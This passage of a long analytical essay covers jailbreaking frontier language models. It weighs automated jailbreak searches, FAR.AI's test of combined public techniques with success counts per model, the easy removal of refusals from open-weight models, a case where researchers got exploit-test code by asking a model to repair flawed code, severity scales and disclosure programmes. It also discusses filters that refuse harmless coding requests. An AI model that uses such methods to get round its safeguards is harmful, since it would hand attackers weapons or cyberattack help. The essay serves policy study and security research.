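This result is quite encouraging for Fable 5. If "thousands of hours" meant 3,000, a universal jailbreak would probably take more than 1,000 hours on average, far longer than any of AISI's published times. But the calculation treats every hour as equally useful. An hour spent trying old prompts from the internet is much less useful than an hour of an AISI expert's time, and Anthropic's total doesn't separate them. The result also applies only to universal jailbreaks, and the government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 three days after its release because of a narrower technique.

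The tests of Astra show how much the answer can depend on who does the testing. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Under these criteria, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI then measured how far it weakened the model's abilities. OpenAI's own searches, which could use the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. The private testers saw mainly which requests each filter blocked. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the private organisations spent, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for their result.

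### When software does the searching

Counting expert hours made sense when experts did most of the work. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that beat Constitutional Classifiers, as a way to generate universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". An expert may need only minutes to run such a program against the next model, while the program sends a huge number of queries. Counting only the expert's time would make the model look much easier to break than it was.

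Computing time is also a flawed measure. OpenAI reports 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6 and 200,000 for Astra, but the Astra figure covers only part of the search and leaves out the computing that the attacking programs used, so OpenAI didn't necessarily search less the second time. OpenAI also says its attackers now achieve more with the same computing. One of them, GPT-Red, is a model that OpenAI trains by having it compete repeatedly in attack and defence, so that it keeps finding new strategies. OpenAI describes it as especially good at prompt injection and also used it to write jailbreak prompts for testing Astra.

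Automating the search for jailbreaks helps both developers and attackers. A developer can search before launch, using information that attackers don't have, and can train the next model on what it finds. An attacker searching a hosted model has to use accounts that the developer can watch and close. But the attacker needs only one working jailbreak, and the AI systems that help with the search keep improving.

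The same trend affects phones, since Calif used AI in its work on the iPhone. But Apple can fix each flaw permanently, while the rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 suggest that a developer who blocks one jailbreak still has many left to find. Automated search is therefore probably more useful to Apple than to a language model developer, at least until each repair to a model blocks a wider range of jailbreaks.

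If attackers automate their work faster than developers can fix weaknesses, jailbreaks could become easier even while the defences improve. The published figures can't rule this out. Experts needed more time to break biology safeguards during 2025, but still needed only hours to break cybersecurity safeguards in July 2026. Astra may have changed this, but so far the evidence comes from OpenAI and from testers using its criteria.

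### Measurements that would settle the question

An independent team would need to test every leading model the same way at launch. It would attack the complete product with no more access than a paying customer has, and the developer would treat the team's accounts like any other customer's. The team would write its own secret questions on biology and cybersecurity, keep them equally difficult from one model to the next, and count a jailbreak only if the answers were about as accurate as an unprotected model's.

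A study of whether newer models are harder to break would search each model for jailbreaks twice, once with the best tools available at the time and once with a set of tools fixed at the start of the series. The fixed tools would show whether defences had improved, and the current tools would show whether attackers had kept up. If the fixed tools took longer with every model while the current ones took the same time, defences would be improving only as fast as attacks.

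The team would add up the cost in money of its working hours, computing, queries and lost accounts. It would publish its failed searches too, with how much it spent on each before giving up. It would also need to publish the share of harmless requests the model refused, because a developer can make any model harder to jailbreak by having it refuse more.

After the developer fixed the first jailbreak, the team would find another and measure its cost. This second figure may be the most informative, because it shows whether successive fixes make a system harder to break. On the iPhone they did, and each defence Apple added forced jailbreakers to find another exploit. If the second jailbreak of a model costs as little as the first, the fixes are only removing individual attacks from a very large supply.

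Suppose the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak with current tools rose from $5,000 to $50,000, then $500,000, over three generations of models, and rose again after each repair. It would then be hard to argue that the weakness keeps jailbreaks cheap, even if no model ever met the absence standard. If the cost instead stayed near $5,000 while developers kept adding layers, the layered view would be wrong about cybersecurity, regardless of the results in biology.

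OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, according to *Path to Astra*. A shared scale would make it easier to compare how serious jailbreaks are, but developers would still have to publish what each one cost to find. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra within about five months, so a year of consistent testing could cover several generations.

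## Whether one secure model matters when others are weak

An owner who wants to run unapproved software on an iPhone has to jailbreak that iPhone. They could buy another phone, but they would have to pay for it and give up the one they liked. Spyware makers can't switch phones, because the messages they want are on their target's phone. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't care which model provides it, so if one refuses, they can try another.

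*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model that attackers can reach, because FAR.AI expects a refused attacker to try other models until they give up, get caught or find one that works. This resembles the darknet argument about copied films, where one weak point also served everyone. FAR.AI gives no data on what refused attackers do next. The argument also holds only if there is a poorly protected model that is good enough for what the attacker wants.

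### FAR.AI's test of four companies' models

There is good evidence that some models are poorly protected. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in June and July 2026. The testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They rewrote the published ones because companies tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts.

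The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, they tried the combination on 24 more, and if at least half of those succeeded, they tried it on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked for at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain. Automated graders checked that each answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful detail.

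| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, although the expert had not designed them for any particular model. They mostly exploited the same weak points as the random combinations. Across the ten pairs of a model (Grok or Gemini) and a domain, the success rates of the expert's and random combinations were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.93).

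The $58 and $278 are average costs across all the jailbreaks found, many of which were variations on the same idea, but an attacker needs only one. Allowing for this, Timm and colleagues estimated that a first universal jailbreak would cost $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. These estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Even so, almost anyone who wanted a jailbreak could afford one.

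FAR.AI overstates one result in its announcement, which describes the $58 attack as getting harmful information in every domain. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak even if it worked in only one domain, and random search found none for biology on any of the four models. The expert's combinations also produced no biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, though they had produced ten on the earlier Grok 4.3.

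Grading errors may partly explain the biology result. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If the graders missed a third for every technique, a technique that got every biology request answered would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. Some techniques could still pass, as ten did on Grok 4.3, but Grok and Gemini may be easier to jailbreak in biology than their zeros suggest.

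This cause is less likely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol. The staff also read 100 answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and on a second look found no successful jailbreaks.

### What no successes in 1,000 attempts can prove

Suppose that a share *p* of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks of Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is:

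(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the combinations would have passed the test. That is a low rate, but 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000. The 500 expert combinations don't lower the limit, because they weren't a random sample.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same calculation. If at most 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker choosing at random has to try at least about 330 on average, which would cost roughly $14,200. Timm and colleagues give the same minimum wherever they found nothing, including for biology on Grok. The minimum therefore reflects the size of their search, and the true cost could be much higher. A search ten times as large that also found nothing would raise the minimum to about $142,000.

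The limit of 0.3% applies only to fixed attacks built from these 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They note that such methods cost more to run but can be especially effective against the best-defended models. In the same month, OpenAI reported that AISI's experts had found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. The two results are compatible because Sol resisted cheap attacks assembled from public techniques, but not attacks by specialists with inside information.

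### A minimum standard for hosted models

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds tested can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI doesn't claim that a passing model is secure. A failure is more informative, because it means the model is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already block.

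FAR.AI recommends layered defences like those Anthropic and OpenAI use, and training models to put the developer's instructions above the user's. It also wants developers to test combinations of techniques as well as single ones. FAR.AI concludes in its announcement that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". That seems right for the attacks in this test, since two companies had blocked them all. Timm and colleagues point out, though, that those companies had spent more than a year improving their defences.

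Other tests also find large differences between companies, but not always the same ranking. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. When attackers could adapt over several messages, their attacks succeeded from about 8% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, though it had done fairly badly against single-message attacks. Claude models had been among the best against single-message attacks, but attackers who could adapt succeeded against them 11% to 16% of the time.

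A model's settings can affect its security as much as which company made it. Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 percentage points. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, so these models might be even easier to jailbreak at lower ones.

FAR.AI's July results also predate newer models from Google and OpenAI. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with biological weapons at 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 11 tries on Neon and 24 on Astra. Gray Swan counts single breaks, while FAR.AI counted techniques that worked repeatedly,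 so we can't tell from these figures whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found.

### Why the holder of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards

Even if every hosted model met FAR.AI's standard, an attacker could still download an open-weight model. Its only remaining protection would be its refusal training, which the attacker could alter. Qi and colleagues found with Llama-2 and Gemma that refusal training can be quite shallow. A small change may therefore be enough to undo it while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact.

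*Illusory Safety* (FAR.AI, February 2025) reported that FAR.AI researchers had removed the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1, then a leading open-weight model, without making its answers worse. The same weakness affected closed models whose developers let customers retrain them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The developer of a closed model can stop offering retraining, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

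Since then, removing safeguards has become easy enough for amateurs. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. People have made thousands of altered models with tools that do this. When the Financial Times and the safety group Alice tested altered models, the models answered prompts about biological weapons and malware.

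Attackers hardly need to alter some open-weight models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

None of these tests involved a model designed to make its safeguards hard to remove. A developer could try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it once its refusals are gone. This should work better against a beginner than against an expert, who could collect the missing material and train the model on it. It would be difficult in cybersecurity, because a model that can find and fix bugs already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

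Refusals in open-weight models are still useful to people who don't want to remove them. A company that runs such a model for its customers wants it to refuse harmful requests, and the customers can't edit the parameters. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan told TechCrunch that businesses that host an open model themselves want it to behave reasonably by default.

### How far open models are behind

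An unprotected model is a good substitute for a secure one only if it can do the job. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a capability score of 51.1%, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's security score was only 47, while the latest flagship models ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5.

A month later, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026) ranked Fable 5 first in both capability and security, and found that open models were catching up in capability while the differences in security hardly changed. On F5's measure, then, one open model had come close to Anthropic's previous leading model but not to its newest. This suggests a lag of about one generation, which is probably a matter of months at the current pace of releases.

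A general score is a rough guide to the danger, though. An open model might match a closed one at summarising reports but be far behind at building exploits, or the reverse. The lag that matters for safeguards is the lag on each dangerous task, which a single index can't measure.

While preparing their test, FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write hundreds of harmful requests and draft the grading guides for the answers. They chose three other open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused. Their purpose was legitimate, but they turned to models with weaker safeguards, as attackers would be expected to if the argument is right, and those models were good enough for the work.

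### Whether a jailbroken model is still a strong one

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, a loss that researchers have called the "jailbreak tax". The loss was large for the two jailbreaks that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4. If all jailbreaks did this, an attacker might be better off using a weaker model that answered freely than breaking the strongest one.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduce a model's capabilities less as models improve. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

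When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, set to reason as long as it could, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the question and the answer. Weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the disguise, while stronger models could decode it and still had enough ability left to answer.

Averages like these understate what an attacker can get, because attackers can choose a jailbreak that does better than average. Prefixes from an automated search with Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. The finding is more believable because Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, and it removes a reassuring argument about their employer's products.

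However, multiple-choice questions test knowledge and short reasoning, whereas many attacks need long sequences of correct steps. Across all the models, scores fell by 21.8% on the set of questions that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the set that required the least. In a preliminary trial of a task with many steps, the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40% on average. But OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 left the model's score on cybersecurity tasks almost unchanged, so jailbreaks don't always lower scores much on long tasks.

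Jailbroken Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, still scored higher on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who can jailbreak the strongest model would therefore often do better to use it than a model one step below. This makes safeguards on the strongest model more important, because if they fail, a drop in the quality of its answers won't protect it.

### Months of protection or a burden on honest users

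Supporters of safeguards on the leading model can accept that other models are poorly protected. They argue that the safeguards limit misuse of abilities only the leading model has, until a less protected model gains them. If that takes six months, defenders have six months to prepare. The delay can help in cybersecurity because Anthropic gives the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted defenders, who can use it to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. A short delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take years.

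Spies' use of Claude Code in 2025 is some evidence for this view. They could have downloaded an open-weight model that nobody was monitoring, but they chose to deceive a closed one on a service where Anthropic eventually caught them. They may have found Claude easier to set up, but most likely they chose it because it did the work better.

Critics reply that strict safeguards mainly inconvenience the people who obey them, because most forbidden requests don't need the leading model. Someone who wants ordinary malware or a plan for a fraud can get it from any of several models, so a refusal from Fable 5 delays them by only a few minutes. A refusal is a bigger obstacle for an honest programmer whose work looks similar, because she has a contract with one provider, follows its rules and can't send her employer's code to whichever model is least protected.

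Each side is right about some requests, because a refusal achieves little unless the answer would be much better than what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic's cyber policy already applies this test to finding software flaws. A developer that applied the test consistently would lift many restrictions as open models caught up. But it would have to check what weaker models can do, and if it lifted a restriction too early, it couldn't take back the help it had given.

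The critics' argument also fails for attackers who try only one model. A teenager who asks about explosives on impulse may stop at the first refusal. Someone who tries five models leaves traces with five companies, although each company sees only the requests sent to its own model unless the companies share records.

### What records of real misuse could settle

The amount of harm that a refusal prevents depends on how many attackers move to another model and how many of those succeed there. If *s* is the share who move on and *q* is the share of those who then get equally good help, the share of attacks that the refusal stops is:

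1 − *s* × *q*

If 80% of refused attackers move on to a weaker model and half of those succeed, the refusal stops 60% of the attacks. If 95% move on and 95% of those succeed, it stops about 10%. FAR.AI's argument assumes something like the second case, while those who want strong safeguards on the leading model assume something closer to the first. Nobody has published good estimates of how many attackers move on or how many of those succeed.

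Timm and colleagues cite people who used AI to plan shootings and bombings, a University of Cambridge study of how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses frontier models, and state-sponsored hacking. These cases show that dangerous people use the models, but not whether a refusal ever stopped anyone or merely sent them elsewhere.

Investigators could learn more if they recorded which models the attacker tried in each serious case, which refused, and whether the one that worked was the attacker's first choice. If most attackers ended up using an open-weight or poorly protected model and did as much damage as they had planned, the critics would be largely right. If they kept returning to the strongest model, or failed with weaker ones, its safeguards would be preventing harm.

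Companies could also study what happens when one of them tightens a filter, as Danaher and colleagues did when NBC left iTunes. After one company began to block a particular kind of misuse, they could check whether attempts at it rose on other hosted models, compared with attempts at kinds of misuse that the company filtered as before. They would have to share data that they normally keep private, and they would miss anyone who had moved to a downloaded model.

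Researchers would need to know what happened to the missing attackers, since a fall in recorded attempts could mean that they had given up or that they were now working where nobody could see them. Police evidence from seized computers could help show which had happened. To judge whether the safeguards were worth having, researchers would also need to know how many honest users the tighter filter turned away and how much work those users lost.

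## How serious a jailbreak must be, and who decides

In June 2026 a US government order took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release, because of one reported jailbreak. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. There was no agreed test to show who was right, and before the end of the month Anthropic had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### From release to recall and back

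Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government the date several times and nobody objected. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

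Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. thezvi reports in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter at about 5:20 p.m. putting both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

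On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with the stricter filter, which blocks harmless coding requests more often. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

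The two sides broadly agree on these events. They disagree about how much the jailbreak mattered and whether Anthropic refused to deal with it.

### What Amazon's researchers got from the model

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and argued in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026) for lifting the controls. She believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its repairs into scripts that tested them.

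Anthropic describes the result a little differently, saying that the model identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a script that checks whether a repair works often has to attack the original flaw. A worried official might therefore see an exploit in a script that a defender would call a test.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a stake in these results, so someone else should confirm them. Moussouris agreed that the report didn't justify the controls, but Anthropic had given her the report. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that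 more than 100 security experts and executives also signed an open letter saying that other models could do the same things. If Moussouris was the only outsider with the report, the other signatories were relying on their general knowledge of the models.

There is less public evidence on the other side. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Amazon's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which appears to be a later statement by Amazon, says the guardrails' most important aim is to keep adversaries away from "deep vulnerability research". Anthropic has nearly the same aim for Fable 5's filter, so the companies may have agreed on what to block and disagreed only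 about whether repairing some planted bugs came close to it.

Anthropic is probably right that the technique gave attackers very little. I would be more confident if Amazon published the report, because the government may have known something it didn't share.

### The government's side

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account on Saturday 13 June. According to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote. He added that the partner and the government both considered the jailbreak serious, and he found it hard to understand how a company that had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon"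 could dismiss a way of operating it.

Sacks has a point about Anthropic's publicity, but his argument starts from the power of the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. If the model is a weapon, any gap in its safeguards looks alarming. Anthropic looked instead at what the jailbreak had produced, and found work that much weaker models could do. The gap should certainly cause concern, but if it has yielded only work of that kind, the attacker doesn't yet have the dangerous capabilities the safeguards are meant to block.

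It is harder to say whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But the new filter took about two weeks to train, so on 12 June the only quick way for Anthropic to comply was to withdraw the model. According to The Decoder, officials also complained that Anthropic hadn't waited for a clearing house that could have approved the release. A presidential order had called for the clearing house only a week earlier, nobody had set it up yet, and the scheme was supposedly voluntary.

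Some people suspected other motives. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" and had been willing to weaken other export controls. Sacks denied any link with earlier disputes, and neither man offered evidence that would settle the question.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi argues that there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when asked. He thinks the White House needs to be able to demand this in an emergency, and that people should give it some deference at first and then examine its claims. This seems right for the first few days, because a company can restore a model but can't take back help it has given to an attacker. But it doesn't justify keeping the model down for 18 days. Anthropic said on the first evening that it had already checked that GPT-5.5 could do what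 the report described, and a government laboratory could have repeated that check quickly.

### Two scales for severity

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version and that its restriction "was bypassed within days". This is true if any bypass counts. Anthropic replied that bypasses differ enormously, and in July it published a draft scale for grading them, Cyber Jailbreak Severity. In November the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware calls strikingly similar to Anthropic's.

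| What the scale asks | Anthropic's draft, lowest to highest | The Forum's draft, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain over existing tools? | Nothing, up to expert-level output with severe consequences | Nothing, up to what the model could do with no safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability, up to many targets and attack types | One action or target, up to unrelated categories of attack |
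| How easy is it to use? | Skilled prompting and many retries, up to success on the first or second try | An expert has to steer, up to a novice getting an automated attack |
| How easy is it to find? | Months of specialist work, up to already public | Heavy spending or special access, up to anyone can look it up |

Anthropic's draft combines the four scores into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops there and the level is CJS-0. A prompt that got the supermarket's assistant to explain custard tarts would have zero capability gain, however easily it worked, because the recipe is in ordinary cookbooks.

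Capability gain and ease of use measure different kinds of skill. One jailbreak might require an expert in prompting but save an expert hacker weeks of work. Another might work for anyone on the first try but report ten flaws, nine of them imaginary. Anthropic would lower the second jailbreak's rating for capability gain, because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which flaw is real.

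Each of Anthropic's levels is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one critical jailbreak is as serious as 125 low ones (5 × 5 × 5). A developer that says it has fixed 100 jailbreaks therefore tells us almost nothing unless it also gives their levels.

People grading a jailbreak can raise its calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one, but they can't lower it. This is a sensible rule for a company grading its own product. However, the company could still set the capability-gain score too low, because that score depends on judgment.

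The Forum scores severity by capability gain and scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and discovery. It adds the two together to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest. Tom's Hardware gives the example of knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic, which an attacker can already pay a black-market service to do. A jailbreak that only matched that service would add no capability and score zero. The Forum says a zero still calls for the company's ordinary enforcement. It is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

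Other people have designed scales that leave capability gain out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* is the share of companies affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of forbidden subjects the technique can be adapted to, and *F* the average quality of the answers. A technique that affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and gets answers with an average quality of 80% scores 6.95.

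The formula is good at finding techniques that every company should worry about, but it can give a low score to a more dangerous jailbreak that affects only one. Suppose a jailbreak works only on the most capable model in the world and gets perfect answers about a single kind of attack that no other tool can carry out. With the same 5 companies and 10 models, *V* is 0.2, *M* is 0.1, *R* is 0 and *F* is 1, so the score is only 3.65. A trick that made every chatbot explain lockpicking would score far higher. Anthropic and the Forum would rank the two the other way round, which is the right order for preventing serious harm.

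### How Log4Shell goes from critical to zero

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a small piece of logging software used in a huge number of programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In an example from Anthropic's draft, a jailbroken model that found Log4Shell that month would be very serious, because no other tool could find it. The same output today would add nothing, because every security scanner detects the flaw. SecurityBrief UK calls this a shifting baseline, since the model does the same thing in both cases and only the alternatives have changed.

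Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for software flaws, a flaw's score doesn't depend on whether other products share it. A hole in one bank's website is no less serious because another bank has the same hole, since customers of both can lose their money. With a language model, the victim usually isn't the person using the flawed product, and the attacker can choose among many products, so it makes sense to ask what the jailbreak added to what the attacker could already do.

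But with a moving baseline, a jailbreak can count as less serious even as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose only one company's model can build a certain kind of exploit. A jailbreak that unlocks this ability is serious. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, the jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero, although the first model is exactly as easy to break as before. If five companies were all in this position, each could truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model added nothing to what people could already do with the other four.

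The scale works well for deciding what one company should fix first, but it can't show whether the industry as a whole is doing well enough. Judging that requires a fixed threshold, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which a model passes or fails on its own defences.

Biology makes the problem worse, and neither draft covers it. If one company leaked a usable recipe for a pathogen, and a second company's model could be jailbroken to give the same recipe, most people would want the second company to fix the jailbreak even though it would add little in theory. Not every attacker will find the leak, and one outbreak could kill a great many people.

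### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

These scales only help if the person who finds a jailbreak can report it to someone. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write in AI Frontiers that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to do so. Both run bounty programmes that pay for successful jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their work for grading against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

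Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is far more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with the company, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference in openness to outside pressure after the recall. They are probably right, since a jailbreak for biological weapons is hardly less serious than one for cyberattacks.

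Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no programme for reporting security flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. Google users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they can't explain the jailbreak method or find out whether anyone acted on the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that some companies may prefer not to know about jailbreaks, because a record of the warning could later help someone sue them for negligence.

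Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. Once Apple has fixed a flaw and people have updated, publishing the details does them little harm. But a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave similar ones working, so a detailed account could help attackers find those or break another company's model. This is a good reason to keep prompts secret for a long time, but not to stop researchers from saying that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to respond, or from warning a rival whose model has the same weakness.

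Gleave and Barton-Cooper want agreements limited in this way, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. It would take reports all year, grade them by one public standard, tell every affected company at once, allow a limited time for repairs, and then publish statistics and credit the finder. A body called CERT/CC has done much of this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

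Their proposal would give more work and influence to organisations like their own, such as Gleave's FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But Barton-Cooper's unanswered email is a strong argument for the proposal. A clearing house would still depend on the companies' willingness to respond, and it would have to guard a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and spies would want to steal.

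A clearing house could also work with people who distrust the companies. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a hobbyist known for publishing jailbreaks, claimed to be withholding a universal technique. Pliny's reputation benefits from the claim, and nobody can grade a technique they haven't seen. But the claim is not absurd, since paid testers have found many universal jailbreaks in other systems. At present, Pliny could show the technique to the company concerned, perhaps under an agreement never to discuss it, or publish it and help attackers. A clearing house could test it in private and announce whether it worked.

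### Whether testing a model is legal

An outsider who probes a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so the developer can close their account. Many software companies promise not to pursue people who look for security flaws in good faith. Gleave and Barton-Cooper warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because the programmes that include the promises often exclude jailbreaks.

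Copyright law adds some doubt, because the American ban on breaking digital locks could in principle apply to a model's safeguards. Phone owners have an exemption from the ban. Researchers asked for one to study bias and other harmful outputs in AI systems, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice.

The Office rejected the exemption because it wasn't convinced that the ban was holding researchers back. Much of their work was sending prompts to a model, which may not break a digital lock. Their difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and closed accounts, which a copyright exemption wouldn't have fixed. But the Office didn't say that jailbreaking a model is always lawful, so a cautious tester still has reason to ask a lawyer first.

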